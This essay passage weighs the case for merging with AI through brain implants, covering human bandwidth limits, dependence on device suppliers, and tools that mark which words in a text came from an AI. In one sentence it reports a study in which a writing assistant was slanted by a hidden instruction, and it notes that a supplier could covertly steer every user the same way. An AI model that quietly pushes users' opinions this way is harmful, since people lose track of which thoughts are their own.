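ProxyMe currently takes 11.6 seconds to respond, which makes it fairly obvious that a machine is involved. The researchers want to shorten or disguise this delay so that the avatar feels more like part of the user. That would make conversation easier, but it would also remove a cue that helps people recognise which words are not theirs. The researchers suggest that future systems may need to track which words came from the person and which from the AI.

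### The argument for merging with AI

Some people think humans can best stay in control by joining more closely with AI. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, has argued that people communicate with computers too slowly, through keyboards and thumbs, and need a much faster connection to keep up with AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a 2023 essay that brain-computer interfaces could cut the time it takes a person and a machine to respond to each other from seconds to milliseconds. With human feedback at each step, he wrote, people would have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI.

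The argument has three premises:

- **Speed:** AI works faster than people can follow, so people who can't keep up will hand over whole plans.
- **Bandwidth:** The connection between person and machine is a major cause of the delay, and a brain implant could carry far more information.
- **Human direction:** With a fast enough connection, a person could direct every step, and this would keep the AI's actions in line with what people want.

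The speed premise already describes many people who use agents, since they can't read everything their agents produce. The other two are more doubtful.

In a 2024 paper, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion. A skilled typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries roughly one bit because the preceding text makes it fairly predictable. Speech, video games and memory contests give similar figures. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even through an implant, and that a telephone would work just as well.

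Defenders can reply that steering takes very little information. At 10 bits per second, a person could pick one of 1,024 options every second. This is a good reply to the claim that people are too slow to direct AI at all. But a keyboard can carry 10 bits per second too, so the reply weakens the case for an implant. Nobody can understand 1,024 options in a second, so whoever draws up the options would have much of the control.

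An implant might also get past the limit of 10 bits per second by reading what the brain processes before a person is aware of it, such as unease about a plan. But the AI would then be acting on its interpretation of that activity, which the person may not have had a chance to check or correct.

Buterin's point about effort is stronger. Suppose a dispute raises ten questions for an AI, and each takes the clerk 15 seconds to ask and a minute to think about. An instant connection would cut the total from 12.5 minutes to 10. Asking would also be less of a nuisance, so the clerk might keep working on the dispute instead of handing it all to an agent. But the clerk would still need ten minutes to think, however fast the AI became.

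The premise about human direction assumes that people can tell their own direction from the AI's. The evidence from writing suggests that they often can't, and some people felt they had tapped a screen themselves when a device had moved their finger first. If an implant supplied a thought in milliseconds, its user might approve every step and still follow the AI's plan. A defender of implants could answer that people may have no influence if AI leaves them behind, and that some is better than none. That is a fair point against fully unattended agents, but people can also keep influence without surgery by making an agent wait before steps they can't undo.

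### When the supplier withdraws the device

A person who merges with an AI also comes to depend on whoever supplies it. Jakesch and colleagues slanted their assistant by adding a hidden instruction of a sentence or two to the text sent to the model. A supplier could do the same to all its users at once, and people who mistook the suggestions for their own thoughts would have little reason to suspect it.

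The supplier can also fail or withdraw support. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an experimental brain implant that detected signs of an approaching seizure and warned her through a handheld unit. She came to feel that the device was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have the implant removed, even though she had tried to buy it. Second Sight, which made retinal implants for blind people, stopped supporting them after it ran into financial trouble, and some users lost their artificial vision when the equipment failed.

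Defenders can fairly reply that these cases show how valuable such devices are, and that better rules could prevent a repeat. Governments could require companies to set aside money for long-term support, or let patients keep their implants. Buterin has argued for open hardware and software that outsiders can inspect, which would make it harder to hide instructions in a device and make repairs less dependent on one company. None of these measures would help users tell an AI's mistaken suggestion from a thought of their own when nobody meant to mislead them.

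### Keeping the boundary visible

Leggett felt united with her implant even though its warnings reached her through a separate unit. So people can feel that a device is an extension of themselves and still tell which information comes from it.

Designers of writing tools could mark where the words came from. *Dead Cognitions* proposes colours that readers can switch on and off, and Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, a tool that keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. If the clerk's letter showed €4,000 in the AI's colour, the clerk or a manager could still see a week later that the figure needed checking. Such marks would help when people forget which parts came from the AI, but they may do less to stop writers' opinions from shifting as they write, since warnings didn't stop that.

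Colouring the words also misses ideas that people take from the AI and rewrite. If the clerk deletes the AI's sentence about paying for 100 chairs and types a new one with the same mistake, every word would be marked as the clerk's even though the mistake came from the AI. To catch this, the program would have to record the suggestions the clerk saw as well as those the clerk accepted. Few people would read the full record, so the program could show a note such as "This amount first appeared in an AI suggestion" beside important items only.

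It may be easier to mark the AI's contribution before it turns into finished work. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) presents a tool that turns a request for a picture, story or video into a diagram. Solid borders show what the user asked for, and dashed borders show what the AI has assumed. Someone who asks for a cat hosting a party might see that the AI has added a patio, and remove it. Eight people, all from the researchers' institution, tried the tool. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no change, they rated their sense of agency at 4.1 on average, but their ownership at only 3.2. One said the clarifying questions had revealed things they hadn't thought through. Because the study had no comparison group, it shows that the design is workable but not that it improves control.

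People can also switch the AI off to see what it contributes. A writer could list their main points with suggestions off, write with suggestions on, and then compare the list with the finished text. The person who meant to write about the benefits of social media would have seen how much the essay differed from their plan. They might decide that the new points were better, but they would know that those points came from the AI.

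The order matters, because an AI's influence can remain after someone switches it off. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports that people who had classified simulated medical images with a biased AI later made the same kind of errors without it. A clerk who has used the same assistant for a year may therefore settle on €4,000 with the assistant off. To find such errors, an employer would need to check the clerk's answers against the facts, for instance by phoning a few suppliers and delivery sites, or against the answers of a colleague who hasn't used the assistant.
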